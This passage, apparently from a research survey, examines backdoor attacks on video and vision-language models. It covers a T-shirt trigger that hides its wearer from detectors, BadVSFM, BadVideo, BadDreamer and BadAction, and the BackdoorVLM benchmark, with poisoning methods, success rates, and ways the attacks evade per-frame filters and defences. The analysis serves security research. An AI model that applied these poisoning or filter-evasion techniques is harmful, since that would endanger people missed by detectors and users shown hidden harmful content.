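Two more videos, in which the bystanders did not know about the experiment, gave 100% on all three detectors. The detectors still found people in other clothes, including versions of the shirt in two colours absent from the training data, so poor filming conditions alone don't explain why they missed the wearer. Average precision on ordinary test pictures hardly changed for YOLO-V3 (86.2 before, 86.1 after) and CenterNet (76.5 both times), and rose by about a point for YOLO-V4.

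The high success rates seem to count only frames in which the bear is visible. In one indoor video the wearer turns a full circle, and Ma and colleagues write that the detectors find the wearer whenever the bear is out of view. Yet CenterNet scores 100% on that video, so the score must exclude the frames in which the bear is hidden. In another video everyone walks away from the camera into the car park, and the detectors find them all. Ma and colleagues mark that result as "not applicable" instead of 0%, which would lower the car park average from 100% to 75%.

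Leaving these frames out makes sense for measuring whether the network learned the trigger, but they matter to an intruder, because a camera behind the intruder would record only a plain blue shirt. Printing the bear on both sides of the shirt would easily fix this, though the detector might respond less reliably to a partial side view.

The attack's success also depends on the detector and on how the victim obtains it. With poisoned data alone, the attack usually succeeded less than 5% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues explain that the detector treated the person without a box as background and didn't learn to associate the shirt with disappearing. When they also changed the training procedure, the average success rate rose to as much as 94%. Only an attacker who controls training, such as an outsourced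 trainer, can make that change. In a separate test, the victim trained a backdoored CenterNet detector further, and the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on average.

### One frame and one visit

An attacker's chance of getting past a camera depends on how success is correlated across frames, as well as on the success rate per frame. Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 90% of frames, and the wearer is in view for ten frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all ten frames would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the detector always missed the wearer in either all ten frames or none, the chance would be 90%.

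Real frames are closer to the second case. The wearer's distance, angle and lighting barely change in a sixtieth of a second, so the detector receives nearly the same picture and will probably produce the same output. Failures occur in runs of consecutive frames, for example while an arm covers the logo.

The next table roughly compares the two measures using Ma and colleagues' success rates for 18 videos, excluding the one in which everyone walks away. A video counts as a complete escape if its success rate is 100%.

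| Detector | Average success per frame | Complete escapes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V3 | 98.1% | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| YOLO-V4 | 98.8% | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| CenterNet | 99.1% | 14 of 18 (78%) |

YOLO-V4 misses the wearer in a larger share of frames than YOLO-V3 but allows fewer complete escapes. The table also shows that the independence assumption is badly wrong. Most of the videos contain several hundred frames. If frames were independent, a 98.1% success rate per frame would produce a complete escape in about one of every 100,000 videos of 600 frames, but complete escapes happened in most of the videos tested.

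Whether the attack succeeds over a whole visit depends on the victim's alarm rule. If one detected frame sets off the alarm, the wearer must go undetected in every frame, but if the alarm requires two seconds of continuous detection, the attack can fail in some frames and still succeed. Judging from the rates and video lengths, no detector found the wearer for much more than a second in total while the bear was visible. An alarm with the two-second rule would therefore probably have stayed silent in all 18 videos, unless the wearer turned away for long enough.

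An attacker who only has to succeed once, for example to unlock a door, can try again after a failure, as with random frame sampling. But if the lighting at that door spoils the trigger, every attempt may fail.

The study's 11,800 frames are also weaker evidence than 11,800 unrelated images would be, because they come from 19 short videos with one kind of shirt and one phone. Filming at 120 frames per second would have doubled the number of frames but added almost no information about other shirts, cameras or places.

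### Why a tracker may not recover

A detector processes each frame separately, so the T-shirt works only while it is in view. A visual object tracker instead receives the position of one object at the start of a video and follows it from frame to frame. To save computation, many trackers search only a small area around their last estimated position.

A brief trigger can have a lasting effect on a tracker. Suppose a person moves five pixels per frame, and the tracker searches up to 100 pixels from its last estimate of their position. If a trigger makes the tracker stay in one place for 30 frames, the person has moved 150 pixels and is outside the search area. Even after the trigger disappears, the tracker won't find the person unless they walk back or it searches more widely. Some trackers also update their stored picture of the object as they run, so a tracker stuck on a patch of wall might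 replace the person with the wall and keep following that instead.

The share of frames with a wrong position would be a poor measure of how long the trigger was visible. In this example, 30 triggered frames at the start of a 300-frame video could cause wrong positions in nearly all the remaining frames, while 30 at the end would affect only about a tenth of the video. A useful test would report when the trigger appeared, how long it lasted and whether the tracker recovered.

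A victim can limit the damage by running a detector on the whole picture every second or so and restarting the tracker when the two disagree. This would not help if the detector had a backdoor for the same trigger, because the system would then have no box from which to start tracking.

### Visible but not suspicious

A cartoon T-shirt worn as a trigger is in plain sight but attracts little attention. The shirt also leaves with the attacker, while a sticker on a road sign stays where someone could notice and remove it. Other triggers are hard to see because the camera detects something people can't see. For example, *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) attacks detectors that use thermal cameras, where the trigger can depend on an object's temperature.

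An ordinary object may also activate the backdoor by chance, just as natural stutters and blur can resemble the triggers of Hammoud and colleagues. If a camera films 2,000 people a day and one in 10,000 is wearing the shirt, an innocent person will disappear from the detector's output about once every five days. Requiring both the blue colour and the bear reduces such accidents but can't prevent them, because anyone can buy the same shirt.

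How soon the owner discovers a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. If a blue T-shirt made an action-recognition model report a fight, a guard would check the footage and see the wearer standing quietly. If the backdoor only removes a person's bounding box, nothing prompts anyone to look, so the owner would have to compare the detector's output with an independent count of the people in the footage.

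## Models that segment, describe or generate video (2025 to 2026)

Action-recognition models and object detectors output labels, but some newer video models outline an object in every frame, write an answer, or generate new footage. These outputs have no target class, so researchers have to define attack success separately for each kind. The trigger may also be in a written prompt or a control signal rather than in the video.

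Most users can't afford to train such models from scratch, so they usually download one and fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller dataset) or hire someone to do this. The typical attacker is therefore a contractor who does the fine-tuning or a stranger who uploads a finished checkpoint (a file of trained weights). Both have the same powers as an outsourced trainer.

### Erasing an object that the user has marked

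In a segmentation model such as Meta's SAM 2, the user marks an object and the model outlines it in every frame. The mark, called a prompt, can be a click on the object, a box around it, or its full outline (a mask) in the first frame. An image encoder turns each frame into features, and a memory bank stores features of the object from earlier frames. A decoder combines these features with the prompt to draw the mask.

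In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who fine-tunes a segmentation model and publishes the weights. The attacker controls the training data, the target masks and the loss. Users can't inspect the training videos, which providers often keep private. At test time the attacker can put a trigger in the video, but the user chooses the prompt. In the main experiments, the attack succeeds on a frame if the model returns an empty mask for the marked object.

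The researchers first used four image triggers with ordinary training. They poisoned 5% of the training data and paired the triggered frames with empty masks. They then trained with their own two-stage method, BadVSFM, using the same triggers. These are the success rates on DAVIS, a set of 150 videos, with a click, a box and a mask as the prompt:

| Trigger | Ordinary training: click / box / mask | BadVSFM: click / box / mask |
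|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 3.5% / 0% / 0% | 93.0% / 92.2% / 48.3% |
| Faint texture in a corner (Blended) | 3.4% / 0% / 0% | 95.3% / 94.1% / 66.1% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 3.5% / 0% / 0% | 85.5% / 87.0% / 43.6% |
| Altered coarse wave patterns (FIBA) | 4.0% / 0% / 0% | 64.9% / 52.2% / 26.3% |

With ordinary training, the image triggers had almost no effect. Even a model without a backdoor returned an empty mask for 2.1% of triggered frames when the prompt was a click.

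Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with gradients, the directions in which training samples push the network's weights. Cosine similarity between two directions runs from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). With the patch and ordinary training, the similarity between the encoder's gradients for clean and triggered frames averaged roughly 0.27. Both kinds of frame pushed the encoder's weights in broadly the same direction, so it did not learn to represent them differently. The prompt also still pointed to the real object, which steered the decoder toward a normal mask.

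BadVSFM deals with the encoder first. Let *f* be the encoder in training, *f*′ the encoder of a clean reference model, and *x*\* a picture that the attacker has chosen. The first stage minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*′(*x*\*)‖² averaged over triggered frames, plus ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*′(*x*)‖² averaged over clean frames

The first term gives every triggered frame the features of the chosen picture, whatever the frame shows. The second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to return an empty mask for triggered frames, whichever of the three kinds of prompt is used, and to stay close to the reference decoder on clean frames.

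Tests of each stage alone support the view that the encoder was the obstacle. With the patch as the trigger and a click as the prompt, training only the decoder gave a success rate of 3.9%, while training only the encoder gave 94.4%. The decoder stage mainly repairs normal behaviour, raising the overlap between predicted and true masks on clean videos from 0.389 to 0.556 (1 is perfect). These tests are better evidence than the gradients, which point in opposing directions under BadVSFM partly because its loss requires them to. But the tests don't show that ordinary training must fail, because the comparison covers only one poisoning rate and five passes through the data.

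A more informative prompt gives the user some protection. A full mask, which marks exactly which pixels belong to the object in the first frame, halved the patch's success rate. But when the attacker poisoned 15% of the data instead of 5%, the success rate with a mask rose from 48.3% to 74.3%.

Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved, but they mostly compare BadVSFM with the failed image attacks. Compared with the clean model, the loss on DAVIS is considerable. With a click and the faint texture, the benchmark's standard score, which averages mask overlap and outline accuracy, fell from 0.526 to 0.411. By the paper's formula, outline accuracy alone fell from 0.41 to 0.23. A user who ran the original SAM 2 on the same videos might well notice the difference. On LVOS, a dataset of longer videos, the score fell only from 0.474 to 0.433.

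Fine-tuning on clean videos, an obvious precaution for someone who downloads a checkpoint, did not remove the backdoor. With clean data equal to 10% of the training set, the patch's success rate with a click rose from 93.0% to 97.8%. The success rate also stayed above 91% after pruning, STRIP, spectral signatures and a newer method that adjusts internal features. Some of these runs are hard to interpret, because after the spectral-signatures defence the clean overlap with a click was 0.820, far above the clean model's 0.642.

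This attack works on the features of each frame and does not rely on how the video changes over time. The test videos carried the trigger in every frame, so the results don't show what a brief trigger would do. SAM 2 might use its memory of earlier frames to find the object again once the trigger had gone, or the empty masks might enter that memory and make the loss permanent, as can happen with an object tracker.

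The researchers also used a leaf, a traffic cone and a baseball as triggers, with success rates of 91% to 94%. They inserted these objects with software, so the test shows that the model can learn an everyday object as a trigger, but not that the trigger would work if the object were filmed. In simulations, the patch still worked after lighting changes, compression and blur, but it was less effective when it was mostly covered or much smaller.

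### Harm that no single frame contains

A text prompt doesn't specify most of what a video shows. A request for a man loading strawberries into a car, for example, leaves out the street, the billboards and the weather. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hide the attacker's content in these unspecified details, so the video still matches the prompt.

The victim downloads a text-to-video model, pays a third party to fine-tune it, and accepts the result if it scores well on standard quality measures. The model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The attacker adds a trigger, a chosen piece of text, to some captions in the fine-tuning data and replaces the matching videos. Training is otherwise ordinary, so the model learns what the trigger should look like in much the same way as it learns any other word.

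The researchers made three kinds of replacement video:

- The two halves of a swear word appear in different frames.
- A background object changes its meaning, such as a billboard whose political message turns into an insult.
- The mood of the scene gradually becomes disturbing, as when a peaceful landscape decays into a wasteland.

To make such a video, a language model rewrites the caption as two descriptions, one of the first frame and one of the last. An image model draws the first frame and edits it to produce the last, and a video model fills in the frames between them. Each video takes 38 seconds to make. Wang and colleagues put the cost of 200 videos at $6.33 in processor time, excluding the fine-tuning.

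The aim is to evade filters that check frames one at a time. Suppose a filter gives each frame a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks the video if any frame scores above 0.8. If each half of the swear word scores 0.1, the highest score stays at 0.1 however many frames the filter checks, because it never scores the two halves together.

This argument applies best to the split word. The billboard video ends with the whole insult visible in a single frame, so a filter that checks that frame could catch it. The decaying landscape is an intermediate case, since a picture of a wasteland may break no rule and the message depends on knowing what was there before.

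Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 videos, of which they had poisoned 200. A multimodal language model received all the frames of each generated video and judged whether the attacker's content was present. Volunteers judged a random sample of 100 videos. The language model also judged whether the video still showed what the prompt asked for. Each cell gives the result for LaVie and then for Open-Sora:

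| Hidden content | Success, judged by a model | Success, judged by people | Prompt content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split word | 84.3% / 80.5% | 92.3% / 79.5% | 74.2% / 72.6% |
| Changing object | 86.5% / 81.6% | 91.6% / 83.3% | 72.8% / 71.0% |
| Changing mood | 88.2% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 93.5% | 76.4% / 74.9% |
| None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 78.5% / 89.6% |

Triggered videos from LaVie matched their prompts nearly as often as clean ones did. On Open-Sora, the share that matched fell by 15 to 19 percentage points, so the hidden content often displaced something the user had asked for.

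The backdoored models would probably pass the acceptance test when the trigger is absent. The researchers measured quality with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower for better models. The backdoored models' FVD was at most 15% higher than that of models fine-tuned without a backdoor.

The volunteers evidently knew what content to look for. This is a sensible way to check whether the model learned the backdoor, but it provides little evidence of the effect on ordinary viewers. They wouldn't expect a split word, and it would offend them only if they put the halves together.

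The same issue affects the filter tests. Two models built for content moderation flagged none of the videos. GPT-4o flagged 12% of them, and 52% when its instructions included a warning that harmful content might unfold over time. The warning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 0% to 12%. GPT-4o's detection rate also rose with the number of frames, from 2% with one frame to 25% with eight and 52% with sixteen.

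A multimodal model used to judge attack success had found the hidden content in 80% to 96% of videos. It probably did better than a filter because it was given a description of the content, whereas a filter has to detect problems without one. The researchers did not report separate detection rates for the three kinds of content, or false-alarm rates for the warning. Both general models have successors as of late 2026, which might do better.

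The backdoor was also hard to remove. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% for all three kinds of content. Small random changes to the prompt had little effect, and larger ones destroyed the user's request along with the trigger.

### A rider missing from the forecast

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene, and other software can act on the prediction. BadDreamer, an attack by Shuai and colleagues on a driving world model, makes the yellow delivery rider vanish from the predicted frames. The data-only attacker supplies some of the sequences a developer uses to fine-tune the model, but does not control the module that plans the car's path.

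The attacker edits the rider into the input frames and leaves the rest of each poisoned sequence as the car's camera recorded it, so the model learns that such a rider disappears. A reviewer who plays the whole sequence will see the rider vanish after the fourth frame, but one who checks only the frames the model must predict will find genuine footage. The attack resembles a poisoned-label attack because the target contradicts the input, even though the target is a real recording.

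Poisoning 5% of the sequences affected the planning module as well as the prediction. Although the planning module had been trained only on clean driving data, it drove on in 90.3% of the cases where it should have yielded, up from 17.5%. In 86.2% of tests, the rider vanished and the planner drove on, compared with 12.5% for the clean model.

Shuai and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner relies on the false prediction, but their results at 2.5% poisoning fit this explanation less well. The rider vanished in 86.2% of those tests, the planner drove on in 83.8%, and both happened in 70.0%. By subtraction, the planner also drove on in all of the 13.8% of tests where the rider remained in at least one predicted frame.

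This may be because the planner receives the world model's internal features instead of the finished pictures. The backdoor may corrupt those features even when the rider is still visible in the prediction. A monitor that checked for vanishing riders would then miss some failures. But these cases are few, and in the looser test, where the rider could be missing from some input frames, the planner did drive on more often when the rider vanished (79%) than otherwise (50%).

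The number of tests is unclear. The appendix lists 28 validation sequences for the attack at 5% poisoning, but no whole number of successes out of 28 gives the 92.5% success rate for removing the rider. Most of the main results would fit 80 sequences. The tests were also "open-loop", meaning the researchers checked the planned path but no real or simulated car followed it.

Objects similar to the trigger partly activated the backdoor. A rider in blue produced the false prediction 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%. Both rates are about twice the clean model's 18.8% for the yellow rider, so the backdoor may also endanger people who only resemble the trigger.

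### Four camera moves that freeze the picture

Interactive video models let a user explore a generated scene. The user supplies a starting picture and a stream of camera moves, and the model generates the video piece by piece as the moves arrive. In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a sequence of these moves as the trigger. When the camera goes straight, turns left, goes straight and turns right, the picture freezes and the model ignores all later input.

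The attacker fine-tunes a published model and uploads it to a platform where others can download it. They choose the data and the loss but can't alter the architecture or the software that runs the model. The attacker inserts the four moves into each poisoned example and replaces all later frames with a still picture. The loss gives poisoned examples three times the weight of clean ones. The poisoning rate is 37.5% of a training set of only 100 clips.

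Wu and colleagues measured success by computing the structural similarity (SSIM) of neighbouring frames after the trigger and subtracting it from 1, so a completely frozen video scores 0. They counted a video as frozen if its average score was 0.27 or less, the lowest value among 100 ordinary videos. By this measure the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time. A video that still moved a little could also pass, but this probably made little difference, because ten volunteers judged 89.6% of the videos to be static.

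Triggers in the starting picture froze the video 26% to 69% of the time, and a trigger word in the text prompt did so 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the stream of actions is the most vulnerable of the three inputs. They may be right, but they chose the poisoning rate and loss weight that suited the action trigger and then trained the other attacks under the same conditions.

The FVD for ordinary videos more than doubled, from 345.7 to 759.1, although they write that the attack preserves the quality of these videos. They base this on a comparison with the other backdoored models, which scored between 758 and 2,125. A user who could compare the checkpoint with the original model would have good reason to reject it. The increase may come from fine-tuning on so few clips rather than from the backdoor, since very different triggers all gave an FVD of at least 758. Fine-tuning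 on 100 clean clips would test this.

Two detectors designed for image-generating models caught a smaller share of inputs triggered by camera moves than of inputs triggered by the picture or text. T2IShield caught 50%, compared with 86% to 100% for the other triggers, and UFID caught 18%, compared with 34% to 54%. Neither method inspects the stream of moves. Requiring a text trigger, an image trigger or both in addition to the moves made detection even harder, but lowered the attack's success rate to between 80% and 85%.

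### Who supplies the trigger

At test time, an attacker targeting SAM 2 must edit the video or put an object in the scene, and the trigger must work with any prompt the user gives. The triggers in BadVideo and BadAction arrive in the user's input, so they avoid the main obstacles to a trigger inside a video, which are the camera, cropping and frame sampling. A service that rewrites prompts before generation could still remove a text trigger.

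This text input normally comes from the victim, which makes it hard for the attacker to deliver the trigger. An attacker who types the trigger into a video generator receives the harmful video themselves. They might do this to embarrass the service or to get banned content past its filter. To reach other users, the trigger must be something those users would write anyway, such as a brand name. But, like stutter or blur, a common phrase is more likely to appear in the victim's tests. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of text open.

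A user could easily make the four camera moves by accident while walking around a generated street. If the backdoor responds only to exact distances and angles, accidents will be rare, but the attacker will need precise control of the user's inputs. A frozen picture does little harm in a game. A freeze could matter more if a program supplied the moves, for example to test manoeuvres in a driving simulation.

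BadDreamer requires access to the road but not to the car's computer. No attacker has to be present at test time, because any delivery rider in similar yellow clothing could activate the backdoor and would then be the person in danger.

### Video language models

A limited search in October 2026 found no study of training-time backdoors in video language models, though one may exist. Recent work on related models uses still images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence against six attacks on models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) plants a backdoor with image triggers in LLaVA, an open model of the same kind.

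The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In its main tests, the attacker controls only the data and poisons about 1% of the fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200 of 20,000. The attacker tries to make the model do one of five things: refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to a normal answer, ignore its safety rules, name the wrong object, or describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one it received.

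These are the success rates for four of the attacks, first on LLaVA and then on Qwen:

| Trigger | Refusal | Added text | Safety rules ignored | Wrong object | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
| Patch in the picture | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Faint overlay on the picture | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
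| Text and image together | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.6% | 77.5% / 38.8% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

When the trigger includes text, the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time for every goal except naming the wrong object. The patch alone almost always fails. With the patch, LLaVA ignored safety rules 32.3% of the time, but this isn't evidence of a backdoor, since the original model answered 35.6% of the harmful requests without any trigger.

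In the combined attacks, the model mostly learned to respond to the text and ignore the image. For refusals, the text alone activated the backdoor at least 99.8% of the time, while the image alone never did. An attacker who combined the two to make the trigger rarer would therefore fail.

A patch can still work if the attacker poisons more examples. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased the patch's success rate for refusals on LLaVA from 0% to 99.3%. This is another reason not to rule out simple image triggers on SAM 2 based on a single poisoning rate.

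The text results probably apply to video too, because the model receives the question as text whether it comes with an image or a video. Qwen2.5-VL also accepts video, so researchers could plant a backdoor using still images and then test the same text trigger on videos. *BackdoorVLM* does not include this test.

The image results are a poorer guide to video because frame sampling may skip the frames that contain a trigger, whereas a still image always reaches the model. The overlay's success rates also differ widely between the two models, so it would be hard to predict its success rate on a third, even for still images.

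A still-image benchmark can't include triggers that depend on the order or timing of frames, or attacks that make a model reverse the order of two events in its answer. It is not known whether a 1% poisoning rate would be enough for such triggers and attacks.

The table below compares the attacks by where the trigger and the harm are located, what access the attacker has during training, and whether the attack depends on time:

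| Work | Trigger | Harm | Attacker's access | Role of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (BadVSFM) | Pattern or object in the video frames | Missing mask in each triggered frame | Fine-tunes the model and publishes the checkpoint | Incidental |
| Wang and colleagues (BadVideo) | Words in the text prompt | Unspecified parts of the generated video | Fine-tunes the model for the victim | Essential for the split word, partly so for changing objects and moods |
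| Shuai and colleagues (BadDreamer) | Rider in the observed frames | Predicted frames and the planned path | Supplies part of the fine-tuning data | Essential, because the rider is present now and missing from the prediction |
| Wu and colleagues (BadAction) | Order of the user's camera moves | Frozen video after the trigger | Fine-tunes the model and publishes the checkpoint | Essential to both the trigger and the harm |
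| *BackdoorVLM* (main tests) | Text, still image or both | Written answer | Supplies part of the fine-tuning data | None, because the inputs are still images |
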